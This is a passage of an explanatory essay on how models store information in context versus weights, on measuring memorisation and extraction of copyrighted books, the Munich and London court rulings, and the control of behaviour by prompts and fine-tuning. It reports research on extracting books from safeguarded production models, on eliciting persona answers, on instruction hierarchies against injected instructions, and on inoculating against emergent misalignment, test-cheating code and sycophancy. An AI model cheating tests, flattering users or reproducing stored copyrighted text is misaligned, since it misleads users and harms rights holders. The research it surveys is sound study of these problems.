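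Tiwari and colleagues found that forcing details of one task into the weights made the next task harder to learn, which is a reason to leave some information in the context. In their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, they write that there is "no good reason" to restrict learning to context or weights alone, and their results support dividing it between the two.

### Is update frequency the only difference?

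*Nested Learning* treats all these parts as memories with different update frequencies, measured in updates per data point. During inference, a transformer's MLP layers have a frequency of zero. The paper gives attention an infinite frequency because attention computes a new result for every query. On this view, pretraining is also in-context learning, with the whole training set as its context.

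The paper illustrates this with a linear attention layer whose fast-weight matrix starts from trained values instead of zeros, so the same numbers store information from both training and context.

Parts of a model that change equally often can still behave differently, so frequency of change isn't the only difference between training and use. Neither a Cartridge nor a LoRA adapter changes during use, and Eyuboglu and colleagues trained both on the same data, yet the adapter damaged general knowledge far more. In the transformer without attention, the weights changed equally often from ordinary and specially trained starting points, but the results were very different. The objective also matters. In a 760-million-parameter model, gradient steps on next-token errors gave a loss of 2.806, while steps that trained each layer to return its own values gave 2.819.

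Updating a weight matrix more often doesn't turn it into a cache either. Gated DeltaNet updates its matrix at every token, and in the tests by Tandon and colleagues it also had an 8,000-token attention window. It found the pass key in a 128,000-token text 7% of the time, no more often than the window alone would. Full attention succeeds because it keeps every token's key and value, which matters more here than how often the memory is updated.

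*Nested Learning* doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because it allows components to differ in their objective and update rule as well as their update frequency. The paper is right that no single frequency separates context from weights. A component that updates every 1,000 tokens, for example, falls between an ordinary model's weights, which are set in one long training run, and a cache, which grows with every token.

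### Where each design crosses the line

The senses of "distinct" from the start, namely origin, role, scope and reach, separate these designs better than frequency does:

| Design | Origin | Role | Scope | Limit on reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartridge | training on conversations about a document | keys and values | requests that load it | what a trained prefix can do |
| Distilled weights | training on answers written with the context | matrices | everyone who uses the new weights | the model's architecture |
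| Doc-to-LoRA adapter | one pass over the document | an addition to matrices | requests that attach it | rank, and what the hypernetwork can produce |
| TTT-E2E | pretraining, then gradient steps on the input | MLP matrices | one run | which layers change |
| Fast-weight product key memory | gradient steps on the input | a lookup table | the run that wrote it | number of entries |
| Optimised prompt | text selected for its results | tokens | requests for one task | what a prompt can do |

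A Cartridge, like a soft prompt, differs from an ordinary prompt mainly in being produced by training. A Doc-to-LoRA adapter differs mainly in how the model uses it. The model computes the adapter from a document without training on that document, as it would compute a cache, but then uses it as part of its weights. TTT-E2E also puts information from a text into the weights, but those changes apply only to that text, since the next one starts again from W₀.

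### Taking the information out again

An operator can delete a sentence from a prompt and recompute the cache. Information that has been converted into weights is harder to edit, and the difficulty depends on how the conversion combined it with other information.

Doc-to-LoRA splits a long document into passages and makes an adapter for each one separately. The total change to a matrix, apart from a scaling factor, is

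$$\Delta W = \sum_{k=1}^{K} B^{(k)}A^{(k)}$$

Removing the pair for one passage therefore removes exactly that passage's contribution, as long as the pairs stay separate. To remove a single sentence, the operator can edit the passage and generate a new adapter in under a second. *Latent Merger* (2026) combines adapters for several documents earlier, inside the hypernetwork, and produces one adapter that has no separate part for each document.

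Cartridges are also separable from one another. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs trained on different companies' annual reports, and the model could answer questions that needed both reports. An operator could therefore also remove one Cartridge and keep the other. But no vector inside a Cartridge corresponds to a particular sentence, so removing a sentence means training the Cartridge again.

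In TTT-E2E, each gradient step starts from the weights produced by the previous one. Deleting a sentence from the first 1,000 tokens therefore changes every later step, and the model has to process the rest of the text again. Restoring the initial weights, W₀, removes the whole text at once. After distillation into the full set of weights, the operator can do this only if they kept a copy of the old weights, and restoring that copy also undoes any later training.

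## Memorisation: telling what was stored from what the prompt supplied

Before removing a text from a model's weights, people need to know that it is there. The usual evidence is that the model prints the text, but the prompt may have supplied some or all of it. A model can repeat a poem from its prompt without having stored it, but if the prompt contained only the title, the model must have produced the words from its weights.

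### Dividing the credit in bits

Suppose we had a reference model, similar to the one under test but never trained on the passage. A model that gives a passage the probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits. With x for the prompt, y for the passage and θ for the trained model, the two contributions are

$$\text{prompt} = \log_2\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)},\qquad \text{weights} = \log_2\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

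This is the count of saved bits that Chlon and Huang use, applied to a single passage.

Suppose the reference model encodes a 100-token passage at 3 bits per token, or 300 bits in total, without a prompt. With a prompt, the trained model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, which comes to about 1.5 bits for the whole passage. A prompt of the 10 preceding tokens reduces the reference model's total only a little. If the prompt instead contains the first half of the passage and a request to print all of it, the reference model can copy that half, which takes about 1 bit, but the rest still takes 140 bits.

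| Prompt | Bits needed by the reference model | Bits needed by the trained model | Supplied by the prompt | Supplied by the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 preceding tokens | 290 | 1.5 | 10 | 288.5 |
| The first 50 tokens and a request | 141 | 1.5 | 159 | 139.5 |
| All 100 tokens and a request | 2 | 1.5 | 298 | 0.5 |

The weights may store the whole passage in all three cases, but the last two tests can't show this because their prompts already contain the wording that the weights might have supplied.

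The short prompt can also work as an address as well as a source, which the table doesn't show. Suppose the trained model needs 40 bits for the passage when it has no prompt. The 10 tokens then save it 38.5 bits, although they save the reference model only 10. The other 28.5 bits help to pick this passage out of everything else the trained model might print, and they are useless without its weights.

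*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) uses only the trained model. It divides the probability of a suffix given its prefix by the probability of the suffix without the prefix. Names such as "United States of America" score low because the suffix is likely even without the prefix. The highest-scoring sequence among the paper's examples had one result in a web search. But the ratio would also be high if the prefix contained the suffix, so it can't replace the reference model in every case.

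Nobody is likely to train a second copy of a large commercial model just to leave out one book. The main measures of memorisation differ largely in what they use in place of that second copy.

### Extraction from a prefix

The standard test gives a model 50 tokens of a training text and checks whether its most likely continuation matches the next 50 exactly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measure the probability of that continuation:

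$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p_\theta(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 90% has a 0.5% chance of reproducing a 50-token passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the model's chance of producing it is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A 0.1% chance corresponds to about 10 bits for the 50 tokens, compared with 150 bits at the reference model's 3 bits per token.

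Tests that require an exact match miss some copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing within an edit distance of five.

Short passages cause the opposite error, because a good model can often guess them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose training data is public. The model completed 10-token endings for 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and 1.8% of comparable passages outside it, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were probably predictable text.

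They replace the missing reference model with reference text. They score comparable passages that the model never trained on, using the same prompts and settings, and use those scores to set the threshold. With 99 such passages and a permitted error rate of 5%, a new passage must score above the fifth-highest of them. This method also accounts for prompts that contain the answer. When the researchers asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 training passages and 3,000 others, it succeeded equally often with both, so the test finds no memorisation. The guarantee is only as good as the match between the two sets of text, and a passage that doesn't exceed the threshold may still be stored in the weights.

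For books and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the probability threshold for a 50-token passage can be as low as 10⁻²⁷, or about 90 bits. A passage slightly above the threshold is more predictable than unseen text, which is evidence that training stored something about it. But nobody could sample the model often enough to produce it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore call a passage extractable only if it is above the threshold and the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

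### The shortest prompt that works

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed another way to limit what the prompt can supply. They search for the shortest prompt, including meaningless ones, that makes the model print a text exactly, and compute

$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{tokens in the text}}{\text{tokens in the shortest prompt}}$$

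A text counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1. By this test, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations, but no random strings and none of the sentences from news articles published after its training.

The measure can detect text that a model has been told not to print. A system prompt telling a Llama 2 chat model not to give famous quotations stopped it from printing one. An optimised prompt still produced the quotation, and was nearly the same length as the one needed without the system prompt. This is expected, because the system prompt didn't change the weights.

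Counting tokens is a poor substitute for counting bits, though. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token of an optimised prompt can carry up to 15 bits. A six-token prompt can carry up to 90 bits, while an ordinary 10-token sentence might need only 30 under our reference model. The prompt can therefore be shorter than the sentence and still hold enough information to specify all of it.

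This seems to happen in practice. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues applied the test to Llama 2 with two quotations of similar length. One was "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and the other was a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. Both passed. Llama 2 may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but a ratio above 1 doesn't establish that it did.

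### How much fits in a parameter

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of predictable text by training models on random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so encoding it takes 704 bits, at 11 bits per token. No model can use fewer bits on a sequence it hasn't seen, so any saving must come from what it stored during training.

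They trained small GPT-2-style models on ever larger sets of these sequences. The total saving rose with the size of the set and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 sequences. The paper's headline figure for capacity is 3.6 bits per parameter. The average across models was 3.5 with 16-bit training and 3.8 with 32-bit training, so most of the additional precision evidently wasn't used for storage.

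The figure depends on the setup. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, which Allen-Zhu and Li derived from made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gets 0.78 with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.0 bits per adapter parameter for one language model and zero in some other runs. In one of the zero runs, training had reduced the number of bits needed to encode an unseen random sequence from 1,068 to about 840. The adapter had learned what random tokens look like in general, but every training sequence still needed at least 704 bits, so none of this learning counted as storage.

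For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues use a real reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more data:

$$\text{memorised} = \log_2\frac{\max\{p_\theta(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

The maximum keeps the result from falling below zero when the reference model predicts the text better. With very small training sets, every training sequence could be extracted from its first 32 tokens, but the extraction rate fell almost exactly to the rate for unseen text when the training sets were large. Morris and colleagues conclude that all the remaining extraction was due to generalisation.

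That conclusion applies to carefully deduplicated data. It doesn't carry over to a novel that other websites quote at length. Limited capacity doesn't rule out storing a particular book either. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model could hold 252 billion bits, which is only 0.017 bits for each of 15 trillion training tokens. But *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, or roughly 69,000 tokens, and at 3 bits per token it would take up less than a millionth of the capacity.

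### Books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues looked for this kind of uneven storage in 14 models whose weights are public. They took 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers used for training, and started a new 100-token test every 10 characters. These are the shares of two books that lay within at least one extracted passage, for three minimum probabilities:

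| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, same book | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, same book | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Most models had memorised little of most of the books, as with *Sandman Slim*. Only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, yet that model had memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*.

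Longer prefixes made more text extractable. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the extractable share rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of prefix to nearly 80% with 800. To check whether the longer prompts were supplying the text, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested a novel published after the model's training. Apart from its copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1% threshold at any prefix length. The additional tokens therefore seem mainly to have helped the model retrieve text already stored in its weights.

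The most extreme test began with "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first six tokens of *Harry Potter*. Llama 3.1 70B continued from its own output, and after at most 3,000 tokens the context contained nothing from the original prompt. The program added the chapter headings when the model tried to stop. The output was nearly identical to the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992. Six tokens can carry at most about 100 bits, so the prompt can't account for the text.

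The source of memorised text in the training data can be harder to identify. Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, reproduced a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These passages were quotations from the Bible and Barack Obama that appear all over the internet. The test correctly detected memorised text, but the model probably didn't learn it from Coates's book.

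### Books in deployed systems

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four public models with safeguards in August and September 2025. They started from a short opening passage of each book and counted only long, nearly exact stretches of text as recovered. In their best runs with *Harry Potter*, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

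These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. A refusal is weak evidence about what the weights hold. Most experiments with the other books recovered 10% or less, although Claude produced almost all of two copyrighted books.

Natural prompts elicit much less memorised text than prefixes taken from the training data. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), the prefixes led to 4 to 57 times as much reproduction on one measure. Models given no prompt, or just one common word, reproduced about as much as those given prefixes, so a natural prompt can steer a model away from stored text as well as towards it. When there was no prompt, the reproduced wording can only have come from the weights.

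### The rulings in Munich and London

In November 2025, two courts considered whether a model can itself be an infringing copy. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion.

On 11 November the Regional Court of Munich I found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models behind ChatGPT, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The court held that this memorisation is a reproduction under copyright law and that the outputs also infringed. It also held that the German exception for text and data mining covers neither the memorisation nor the outputs, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

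The prompts mattered to the case because they were simple. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I — 11 November 2025* (2025) describes GEMA's argument that the chatbot reproduced large parts of the lyrics verbatim in response to simple user queries. A request for a song's lyrics contains the title and hardly any of the lyrics themselves, like the 10-token prompt in the example. The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rather than the users who wrote the prompts.

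The English High Court had ruled on 4 November that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy. Getty had dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that any took place in the UK. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that it had also dropped its claim about outputs. The copyright ruling therefore doesn't settle what a prompt contributes to an image or who is responsible for the result. The remaining question was whether Stability had imported or distributed an "article" that was an "infringing copy". *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) reports that, on the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored an infringing copy.

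The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy without storing a copy, because making the model in the UK would have involved infringement. The English judge rejected that reading of the statute. She didn't have to rule on a model that could output the claimant's work from a short prompt, as the model in the Munich case could.

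Both cases went to appeal. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and the case is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The lower court declined to refer it to the EU's Court of Justice, but the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that a Hungarian case already before the Court of Justice, C-250/25, raises related questions. In London, the trial judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026* quotes her as saying that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on this point. Hogan Lovells lists that appeal as pending too. Getty's case gives the Court of Appeal little occasion to say how to detect a stored copy.

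### Can weights contain a copy?

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that a model's weights can contain a copy of a work. By their definition, a model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct a nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. If the prompt didn't contain the wording, they write, it must be in the model's parameters, because "there is nowhere else it could be." American law defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. Weights on a disk seem to meet that definition, even though nobody can locate a particular paragraph of a novel in them.

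*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) replies that reconstructing a text doesn't necessarily show that the model contains a copy. The objection is strong when the prompt is long or optimised, or the passage is short, as the Brunson remark shows. It fails as a claim about information when a model reproduces a whole novel starting from six tokens. The paper also cites Bracha's argument that copyright protects expression and doesn't cover the physical side of copying, a legal objection that no measurement in bits can answer.

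I think it is best to accept that the information is there and ask how easily it can be extracted. Every model gives some probability to every text, so "one can reconstruct it" needs a limit on how difficult the reconstruction can be. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) argue that under current American law, courts will most likely find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract, though they consider this an unsatisfying policy. US courts hadn't ruled on the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote. Under such a test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably count as containing a copy of *Harry Potter*, but a passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁶ wouldn't count as a copy, even if a matched comparison showed that the model had memorised it.

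This makes the legal status of the weights depend partly on prompts that may never be written. An encrypted file similarly needs a key to be read, but a key is useless without the right file, while a long enough prompt can supply the text to almost any capable model. A court would have to limit what the prompt may contain, or compare the result with one where memorisation is impossible, using a different model or text.

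### If the same text could sit in either place

Several methods move information between weights and context, but credit can still be divided between the two in bits because the calculation uses only probabilities. A Cartridge from which a model can reproduce a document plays the role of context, yet Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument applies to that file as much as to a weight matrix. Something in the system has to supply the wording, and removing each file in turn shows which one does.

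Both sides of the copyright dispute have made arguments that fail. A KV cache holds only computed numbers, yet a model can repeat its prompt from them word for word. Defendants therefore can't rule out stored text by saying that weights hold only statistical correlations. Every training text contributes to the weights, but contributions can cancel out, and the test found hardly any of *Sandman Slim*. Plaintiffs are therefore wrong to describe models as machines that store all their training data.

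Who supplied the text still matters. If a user pastes in a poem and asks for it back, the user provided the copy, whether the system holds it as cache entries or as a temporary adapter. But if the developer's training stored the poem in the weights, every user of those weights could extract it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues point out that each download of an open model could then count as distributing a copy. Llama 3.1 70B had about 105,000 downloads in May 2025, and statutory damages in the US can reach $150,000 per work.

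The difficulty of removing text from weights also matters for court orders. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in the model as well as in its outputs, or face fines of up to €250,000, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). Fine-tuning a model to forget the text may not be enough to comply. Schwarzschild and colleagues examined a Llama 2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget *Harry Potter*. Schwarzschild's team could still elicit 50% of the correct answers about the books, compared with 57% before the fine-tuning, and the model also answered correctly when asked in Russian.

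## Controlling behaviour by prompt and by fine-tuning

A developer who wants a model to stop reciting song lyrics can forbid it in the system prompt or fine-tune the model to refuse. The same choice comes up with almost any behaviour, from the language of the answers to the topics a model should avoid. The two methods differ in several practical ways:

| | System prompt | Fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
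| Who can apply it | anyone who controls the text sent to the model | whoever holds the weights, or customers of a provider that offers fine-tuning |
| How long it lasts | the runs that include it | until someone replaces the weights |
| Whom it affects | users of the product with that prompt | everyone who uses the new weights, or requests that attach the adapter |
| How to remove it | delete the text and start a new conversation | restore the old weights or detach the adapter |
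| Long conversations | the instruction competes with more and more text | the weights stay the same, but the context can outweigh them |

Deleting an instruction halfway through a conversation doesn't remove all of its influence, because the answers the model wrote while following it are still in the context. Undoing a fine-tune without a copy of the old weights is harder. The attempt to make Llama 2 forget *Harry Potter* suggests that further training may only hide what earlier training stored.

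System prompts have less effect in long conversations. Software that shortens a conversation to fit the context window may cut or reword the system prompt. The prompt can also receive less attention as the conversation grows, just as a short trained prefix receives little attention when the input is long. The effect of fine-tuning doesn't weaken in this way, because the same matrices process every token, but a long context can still override the fine-tuned behaviour.

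### How many examples outweigh a trained default

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how much context this takes. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, half of which fitted a character such as a psychopath or someone who believes life has no meaning. Post-training makes the model unlikely to answer as these characters would. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions, each with the character's answer. They also steered the model with a vector equal to the difference between its average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts.

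If p is the probability of answering as the character would, their formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength. The starting point b and the constants a, γ and α come from fitting the formula to the model's answers.

Suppose that b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without examples or steering, p is 1.8%. Sixteen examples raise it to 50%, and 36 raise it to 88%. Steering that subtracts 2 from the right-hand side raises the number of examples needed for 50% from 16 to 36. The effect of a given shift on p depends on where p starts. Adding 2 to the right-hand side raises p from 1.8% to 12%, but from 50% to 88%. This is why a few more examples can suddenly change a model's behaviour after many earlier ones seemed to do little.

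The formula predicted the model's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98 across five characters. It fitted averages over many questions rather than individual answers, and it failed when the steering was very strong. In one other model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret the examples as evidence and the steering as a change in the model's prior belief. The fit can't confirm this interpretation, because the formula contains only the sum of the two and would look the same if steering supplied extra evidence. They also didn't fine-tune the model. Adding a vector at every position is equivalent to adding a new bias, so fine-tuning might shift b too. A fine-tune that only lowered b would make a behaviour harder to bring out with examples, but not impossible. In the example, moving b from −4 to −8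 raises the number of examples needed for a 50% chance of the behaviour from 16 to 64.

### Why models obey system messages

A transformer's architecture gives a system message no priority. The message is a stretch of tokens near the start of the context, marked off by formatting, and the model processes it with the same matrices as everything else. Models follow system messages because training rewarded answers that followed them.

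In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI explicitly trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this priority, which they called the "instruction hierarchy". They fine-tuned it on conversations in which, for example, a user's message or a web page contradicted the system message, and the correct answer followed the system message. The model also became better at resisting some kinds of attack it hadn't been trained on. By 2025, the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, placed the company's own rules above a developer's instructions, and the developer's above a user's. By default, instructions inside web pages and tool outputs had no authority.

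An instruction may have no effect on a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen-2-7B several instructions to write code that passes the one test shown but fails on other inputs. None of the instructions worked. The researchers suspect this is because they used the base version of the model, which was trained only to predict text.

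Which prompt wording works also depends on training, and can be partly arbitrary. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of training for the base model Olmo-3-7B, using 10 billion tokens in which they had replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". When prompted with "Think duck duck goose", this model solved 17% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, compared with 6% for a model trained on the original text. Its accuracy with "Think step by step" also rose, from 12% to 15%, so the swap may not explain the whole gain.

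In another run they replaced "okay" with "chicken" in the training text, where many of the worked solutions had started with "Okay". When they made the new model start its answer with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of the problems. The model trained on the original text solved 2.4% with the same opening and sometimes invented a problem about chicken nuggets. In other contexts the new model still used "chicken" for the bird or the food.

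### What an instruction does to activations

In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) studied how complicated a change an instruction makes inside a model. They gave a model the same texts under two prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", and recorded the activations at the last input token in every layer. They looked for a single rule that would turn the activations under one prompt into those under the other for every text. They tested three language models and three models that also process images, using six sets of texts or pictures.

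They tried five kinds of rule, each more flexible than the one before:

1. a shift, which adds the same vector to every text's activations;
2. a shift with a rotation or reflection and one overall change of scale;
3. the same, with a separate scale for each axis after the rotation;
4. an affine map, which adds a vector and multiplies by any matrix;
5. a nonlinear map, computed by a small neural network.

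On held-out texts, the shift explained the largest share of the change. Allowing an affine map added the next most, followed by allowing a rotation. Separate scaling and the nonlinear map added the least. Describing prompting as a shift plus a smaller rotation therefore leaves out the second-largest part, which is the affine map's contribution.

A small example shows why shifts and rotations aren't enough. Suppose there are four stories, a happy and a sad one about careers and a happy and a sad one about travel. Under the topic prompt, their activations are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), where the first number represents topic and the second represents emotion. The two career stories are 2 apart, and the two happy stories are 6 apart. Under the emotion prompt, the happy stories should be close together. No shift or rotation can bring them closer, because both leave distances unchanged.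 Multiplying the first number by 1/3 and the second by 3 puts the happy stories 2 apart and the career stories 6 apart.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte also replaced one layer's activations with each fitted rule's output and let the model continue. The shift alone moved the answers a long way towards the second prompt's question, perhaps because later layers can use it as a signal of what to report. The more flexible rules brought the answers closer, and the affine map was the first to nearly recover how the texts were grouped under the second prompt.

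An affine map consists of a fixed matrix and a bias, as do a layer's weights. For a given instruction and kind of text, the prompt therefore acts approximately like a weight edit. However, the study didn't compare prompts with actual fine-tunes, and the fitted maps transferred only partly to other texts. The maps are also complex. Activations in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 numbers, so the matrix has 16.8 million entries, which the study fitted with at most 1,920 stories.

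### Better mathematics from an opening, an edit or training

Wang and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they produced nearly the same improvement in three ways. They worked with base models, mainly Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B, and noticed that Olmo's correct answers often began with a full stop and a blank line, usually followed by "Okay".

In the simplest method, they supplied an opening and let the model write the rest. They took the 20 most likely openings of up to two tokens and chose the one after which repeated attempts most often agreed on the final answer, without checking whether the answers were right. The chosen opening was a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" for Olmo, and "Alright" followed by a comma for Qwen.

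They compared this with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and changed weights throughout the model. These are the percentages of single attempts that were correct:

| Model and benchmark | Base model | Opening supplied | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |
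| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2 | 86.6 | about 87 |
| Qwen3-14B, AMC 23 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |

AMC and AIME are mathematics competitions, and AIME is the harder one. On AIME, Olmo's opening recovered only about half of the gain from reinforcement learning.

The remaining method was to edit one matrix, the output matrix of the last MLP layer, so that the model would write the opening itself. Let G be the gradient of the opening's log probability with respect to this matrix, calculated from ten problems, and let C be the average of hhᵀ over the layer's inputs h from ordinary text. The edit is

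$$\Delta W \propto G\,C^{-1}$$

Using G alone as the edit would make the opening more likely, but would also change the model's behaviour on other text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the edit in directions where ordinary inputs tend to be large. If the average squared input is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and G is equal in both, the edit is 100 times smaller in the first.

Wang and colleagues scaled the edit until the average probability of the opening was 95%. Both models' accuracy was then close to what it was when the opening was supplied. The edit raised perplexity on ordinary web text by 0.04% for Olmo and hardly at all for Qwen, while reinforcement learning raised it by 0.41% for Olmo and 0.09% for Qwen.

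Reinforcement learning seems to have worked largely by making the same openings more common. It raised the probability of Olmo's opening from 0.14 to 0.65 and that of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. The base Olmo model solved 77.7% of MATH-500 when it continued openings written by the trained model, while the trained model solved only 43.7% when it continued openings written by the base model. The second figure may understate the trained model's ability, because these openings ran to the first blank line and some could already have contained a wrong answer.

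The supplied opening affects one answer, whereas the edit and the reinforcement learning affect everyone who uses the new weights. But even with new weights, the improvement depended on the prompt. The trained Olmo model scored 75.0% with the prompt from its training and 52.8% with a prompt that asked for the answer in a different format. Supplying an "Okay" opening raised the second score to 77.5%.

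None of the tested openings raised the base Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy above about 2% with the main prompt, so an opening helps only if training has linked it to something useful. An opening also adds little once later training has made good reasoning the default. On the finished chat version of Olmo, it raised accuracy from 92.1% to 93.7%.

### Instructions that change what training teaches

A prompt can also affect the weights if it is present during fine-tuning. In October 2025, two teams described a method based on this, which both called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction asking for an unwanted behaviour to the training examples, trains the model on them, and then removes the instruction.

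In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation. The researchers trained another copy on the same answers, but with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." When this prompt was removed after training, the model almost always answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model tended to answer in Spanish without capitals.

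In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. The trained model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish half had the instruction and the French half had none, the model reliably answered in French.

The method also worked on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced these answers, and the model still learned to write insecure code. A more specific prompt, which told the model that its code often has a subtle error, also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect.

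Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training changes the weights less. Suppose the model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 1% without the instruction and 99% with it. The gradient for that word's score is its probability minus 1, which is −0.99 without the instruction and −0.01 with it. The instruction makes this gradient 99 times smaller, while the gradient for capital letters stays about the same.

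One experiment tested whether the instruction's effect depends on what the model already knows. Qwen2.5-7B was first taught that an assistant named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. A system prompt that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after that training. The weights determined how the model interpreted the prompt, which in turn affected how further training changed the weights.

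Wichers and colleagues used the method in four settings: code that cheats on tests, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers, and abusive replies. In the coding setting, they trained Qwen-2-7B only on solutions that cheated, but with two of their four inoculation prompts, it wrote more correct solutions than before training.

The researchers expected prompts to work best if they strongly brought out the unwanted behaviour in the original model. The correlation between how strongly a prompt did this and how well it worked was 0.90 for the reviews, 0.69 for abusive replies, and 0.57 both for agreement with users and for cheating by another model, Mixtral. But Qwen-2-7B ignored every instruction to cheat, and the same instructions still inoculated it. Perhaps the instructions made cheating somewhat more likely but still too rare to observe, or perhaps the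 model learned to follow them during fine-tuning. The meaning of the instructions mattered, since unrelated ones worked much worse.

Small differences in wording can matter too. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much more effective at reducing agreement with users than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

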